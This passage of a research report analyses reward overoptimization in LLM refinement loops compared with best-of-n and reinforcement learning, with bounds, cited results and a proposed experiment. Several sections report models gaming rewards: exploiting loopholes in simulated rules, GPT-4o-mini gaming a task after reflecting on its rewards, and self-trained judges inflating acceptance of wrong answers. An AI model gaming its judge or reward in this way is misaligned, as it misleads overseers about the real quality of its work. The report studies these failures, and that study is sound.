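Prompt revision and selection can also reinforce each other. If a system picks the best of several answers to a revised prompt, the best-of-n formula bounds the divergence from the model with that prompt, not from the original base policy. Wahi notes that adding the divergence caused by the revised prompt does not give a valid bound on the total divergence from the base policy.

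Suppose a revised prompt raises the frequency of an exploit from one answer in 1,000 to one in ten, a shift of 0.37 nats if nothing else changes. If the judge always scores the exploit highest, choosing the best of 16 answers returns it 81% of the time, compared with 1.6% under the original prompt. The final answers are at least 5.1 nats from the original base policy. This is more than the sum of the two steps, which is at most 2.2 nats because best-of-16 adds no more than 1.84 nats relative to the revised prompt.

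## Which overoptimization findings carry over to refinement loops

Gao and colleagues tested only best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and left other ways of optimizing against a reward model to future work. Some known overoptimization results follow from mathematics that applies to any procedure, including a refinement loop. Others depend on how best-of-n picks drafts or how training changes a model, so each of those needs to be checked separately for refinement loops.

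### The ceiling and the best-of-n formula

The $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ ceiling on reward gain also holds for refinement loops, because its proof uses only the distribution of the final answers. The KL term must be the marginal divergence of those answers, and the judge's score for a text must not depend on what came before it.

In best-of-n and reinforcement learning experiments, the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a researcher could estimate one from the other. This relationship does not carry over to refinement loops, whose gains can fall anywhere under the ceiling. The loop that translates everything into French diverges by 13.8 nats and gains nothing, while the loop that repairs the ten-feature notice gains 5 of the 5.9 points its divergence allows.

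The formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ fails for refinement loops because the drafts are neither independent nor samples from the base policy. A loop with four rewrites produces five drafts, so the formula would give 0.81 nats regardless of the content of the critiques.

### The rise and fall of true quality

The gold reward sometimes rises and then falls in a loop. Human scores for GPT-3.5's essays, for example, fell in the last round. But nobody seems to have fitted a law to such a curve, and it would be hard to do because Gao and colleagues' laws depend on the distance from the base policy, which is usually unknown for a loop. Results from early rounds also predict later ones poorly, because a loop writes new answers in every round, whereas best-of-n moves weight towards the top of a fixed ranking as n grows.

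Accepting a rewrite only when the score rises does not prevent the true score from falling. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this with a benchmark that counts the tasks a program solves within a time limit. The true score counts all the tasks the program would eventually solve. In one version of the example, the first program solves 20 tasks, all too slowly to count on the benchmark. Every update raises the benchmark score and lowers the true score, until the last program solves only 10 tasks, all within the limit. The two scores are now equal, so someone who watched only the gap between them would think the updates had fixed the problem.

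### Proxy score as a common axis

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached fairly similar gold rewards at the same proxy reward. The same may be true of refinement loops, but their results could also differ.

Best-of-n changes how often each score occurs but leaves the mix of answers at each score as it was in the base policy. A loop can change that mix. Let $q_s(s)$ be the share of the loop's answers with score $s$, and let $g_q(s)$ and $g_0(s)$ be the average gold reward at that score under the loop and the base policy. Compared with a selection method that produces the same distribution of scores, the loop's gold reward differs by

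$$\sum_s q_s(s)\,\big[g_q(s) - g_0(s)\big].$$

If rewritten notices that the judge scores 8 are as good as first drafts with the same score, the difference is zero and the proxy score works as a common axis for comparing them. If rewriting adds invented details to the notices that score 8, the difference is negative. It can also be positive, when critiques lead to real repairs that don't change the judge's score.

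Training can change what a score means in this way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems with little reasoning and judge its own answers without a reference solution. After Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted, its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou's error rates imply that about 28% of the accepted answers were correct before training and 21% afterwards. Without this training, selecting among the original model's answers could not have made an acceptance less reliable on any given problem.

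The axis is also unreliable if the judge drifts, as GPT-3.5 did with the essays, because the judge then gives the same score to worse work in later rounds.

### Model size

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner when the reward model was kept fixed, and that larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. In the essay experiment, Pan and colleagues found a smaller gap between the judge and human raters with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 replaced both the writer and the judge. GPT-4's better judging could explain the smaller gap, so this result may not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size.

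The writer's size may still matter, because a larger model follows critiques better, which affects how much pressure the loop applies. The falling rewards of the 8-billion-parameter model in Test-Time Preference Optimization suggest this effect. It is unknown how much quality a larger writer loses at a given proxy score.

On tasks with right and wrong answers, a capable writer also limits how far the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy, because this gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the same 4-billion-parameter model reason at length on a variant of the mathematics test, it started at 84% accuracy. The gap after training was 9 percentage points, compared with 74 when the model reasoned little. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them.

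### Stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The counterpart in a refinement loop is a cap on the number of rounds, which is easier to impose but weaker. Unlike a KL penalty, a cap doesn't discourage large changes, and the first rewrite alone may move the answers a long way. Wahi makes a similar point about loops that revise prompts, where a single edit can replace a large block of text and many small edits can add up to a large change.

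Refining until the judge's score stops rising is risky because quality may already be falling by then, as it was in GPT-3.5's essays. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models on simulated institutions whose rules contained loopholes. When they extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five simulations, most runs reached their best scores early, but the models kept finding new loopholes to the end.

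The best cap on the number of rewrites also varies. A cap of one would have been enough for GPT-3.5 on most of the essay rubric, but it would have stopped GPT-4 before its later gains in human ratings. A developer can find the best cap only by measuring the gold reward.

Refinement loops that edit lightly may overoptimize less. The training algorithm PPO discourages each step from moving far from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues noticed that this seemed to reduce overoptimization more than an explicit KL penalty did, but they could not explain why. A loop that keeps most of the previous draft also takes small steps, but no one has tested whether this reduces overoptimization in the same way.

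### Adding up distances over rounds

Gao and colleagues' prediction for repeated rounds of training assumes that the distances $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ add up, which is true only if every round shifts the policy in the same direction. Shifting a bell curve by $a$ standard deviations gives a divergence of $a^2/2$, so the distance is proportional to $a$, and $k$ equal shifts in one direction multiply it by $k$. If each round instead changes an unrelated feature, the divergences add up and the distance grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. The ten-feature notice is an example of this second case, since each feature that the loop guarantees adds $\ln 2$ nats. A round can also undo earlier changes and bring the answers back towards the base policy.

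The assumption that every round covers the same distance is even less plausible when the edits shrink. On the curve that Wu and colleagues fitted to GPT-5.5's revisions of abstracts, ten rounds of edits add up to about 2.5 times the size of the first. Edit size is only a rough guide to distance, but a loop that returns most texts unchanged is unlikely to keep covering the same distance.

Even if the distances did add up, the predicted benefit of extra rounds would not follow, because it comes from training a new reward model for each round. A loop normally keeps the same judge and therefore the same errors. Training that carries its policy from round to round may also settle, as loops do. Wolf and colleagues warn that such a policy can lose its variety and leave later rounds with nothing to optimize.

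### The limit set by preference data

The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of preference comparisons does not hold for most refinement loops, because the writer usually already has some information about the reward.

A much weaker limit still holds. Each comparison has two possible results, so $M$ comparisons carry at most $M \ln 2$ nats. If they are the only outside source of information, then by the information bound they can raise the gold reward of the final answers by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2M\ln 2}$ above what the writer already expected for those answers. This limit is too loose to be useful in practice. With 10,000 comparisons it is 118 standard deviations, while the original limit is 3.3 if one answer in a hundred suits the prompt.

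Many loops use a prompted judge, which has not been trained on a known number of comparisons. Its developers may still tune the prompt on a few labelled cases, and the judge can be just as unreliable. Wahi describes a judge of code quality that agreed with 80% of the labels on the 15 cases used for tuning, but with only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Assuming its verdicts on the first 15 did not change, it agreed with about 41% of the labels on the other 39. A model supplied the labels, so some of the disagreement may be due to labelling errors.

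### The case that loops are gentle

Loops may put little pressure on a score because they soon stop changing the text. GPT-5.5 usually returned an abstract unchanged within a few rounds, and models that revised without feedback hardly improved their checklist scores. The essay experiment, the best-known case of a loop going wrong, is weak evidence of strong pressure because most of the gap for GPT-3.5 came from drift in the judge.

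Liu and colleagues compared several methods on their simulated institutions, giving each the same number of attempts. They measured the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

| Simulated rules | Best-of-n | Iterative prompting | Evolutionary prompting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on real regulations | 53.8 | 42.8 | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Invented | 44.2 | 46.5 | 52.4 | 52.0 |
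| Invented, set in fictional worlds | 60.6 | 50.9 | 59.5 | 52.1 |

Iterative prompting is the closest of these to a refinement loop, and it found fewer loopholes than best-of-n on two of the three sets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's fixed weights, which keep it close to what it would have written at first. The feedback in their loop only listed which loopholes were now closed and didn't criticize the drafts, so a loop with useful critiques might do better. Finding a loophole is also different from raising a score, and no method came first on every set.

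### The case that loops are forceful

With good feedback, a refinement loop can direct every rewrite toward a higher score. Test-Time Preference Optimization beat best-of-60 sampling with a quarter as many answers. In a separate result, reflecting on its own rewards led GPT-4o-mini to game a task that it never gamed in independent attempts.

Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this advantage for a model that mixes several writing policies. The number of drafts best-of-n needs depends on how often the whole mixture produces the best answer. For a loop that learns from its earlier drafts, the limit on that number depends only on the policy most likely to produce that answer. In the earlier example with a careful and a careless policy, independent sampling from the mixture would take 17 tries on average, while the careful policy alone would take between two and three. If the judge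 overrates some kind of bad answer, a loop can reach that kind of answer just as quickly.

The writer and judge may also share errors, and replacing the judge may not help much. Zhou trained Qwen3 on its own verdicts, then showed its wrong answers to judges from other model families.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen3 model | 65% | 91% |
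| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Selection alone can exploit such errors. In a separate test, Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and choose among them by its own judgement. The model accepted about 47% of single programs and about 88% of the chosen ones, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A refinement loop built from this model would start with the same programs and the same judge.

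The evidence that refinement puts weak optimization pressure on the reward signal comes largely from loops with little or no feedback, while the evidence for strong pressure comes largely from loops with informative feedback or repeated selection. Neither set of evidence establishes how much true quality a loop loses for each point of proxy reward it gains, compared with best-of-n.

### An experiment to settle the question

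No published study seems to have run best-of-n, reinforcement learning and refinement loops against the same proxy and compared how the gold reward changes under each. Liu and colleagues ran similar methods on one score, but counted loopholes instead of measuring gold reward. Li and colleagues used the same reward model to guide their loop and to train a copy of the base model, then compared the results on benchmarks without tracking a gold reward. Zhou optimized judges by training and by best-of-n, but on different tasks and without a loop.

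Aouad and colleagues' experiment would be a good starting point. It has an open 4-billion-parameter base model, which researchers could also train, and a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. Their proxies can't write critiques, so the new experiment needs a judge that can both criticise and score. Researchers could train it on comparisons labelled by the gold model and keep its weights fixed. It should see one draft at a time, without the history. They would then optimize its score in these ways:

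- best-of-n, with up to several thousand drafts
- reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, measured at regular intervals
- the four versions of the loop (rewriting without a critique, critique only, critique with score, and selection by score), measured after each of 16 rounds

For each method, one graph would plot gold reward against proxy score, and another would plot gold reward against the best-of-n equivalent. Once the judge prefers an answer to a fresh draft about 99% of the time, the win rate gives a poor estimate of the best-of-n equivalent, so researchers should estimate it by matching average proxy scores instead.

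The experiment needs many prompts. Suppose gold scores vary by one standard deviation among answers to the same prompt, and the difference between two methods varies by half that much from prompt to prompt. With 16 answers from each method to each of 128 prompts, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.054 standard deviations. Using 512 prompts with four answers from each method keeps the total number of answers the same and lowers the standard error to 0.038.

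Reinforcement learning experiments also need several runs. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma, the judge's acceptance rate became inflated in three of five training runs and stayed flat in the other two. If 60% of runs show this inflation, a study with one run would miss it 40% of the time, and a study with three runs would miss it about 6% of the time.

Human raters should score a sample of answers from every method, because a gold reward model may make the same errors as the judge. Repeating the experiment with the base model as its own judge would show whether self-refinement adds a separate risk.

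| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Loops never pass a best-of-n equivalent of about 4 | Loops are gentle, and drift in the judge is probably a bigger concern than optimization pressure |
| Loops go further and have the same gold reward as best-of-n at each proxy score | The proxy score is a common axis, so developers can find a safe limit with best-of-n and apply it to loops |
| Loops have a lower gold reward at the same proxy score | Rewriting exploits errors that selection mostly leaves alone, so loops need a lower limit |
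| Loops have a higher gold reward at the same proxy score | Critiques improve quality in ways the score misses, so refinement is the safer way to reach that score |
| Rewriting without a critique does as well as the full loop on both measures | The pressure comes from what the writer already knows, so restricting the feedback would not reduce it |
| Loops lose quality only when the base model judges itself | Errors shared by the writer and judge are the main problem, and a separate judge would help |

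Testing with one judge would not be enough to rank the methods in general. As Wahi's counterexample showed, the damage depends on which answers the proxy overrates and which of those a method can reach. Researchers should repeat the comparison with several judges trained on different data. If loops do worse than best-of-n with some judges and better with others, developers will have to test each new judge with the loop they intend to use.
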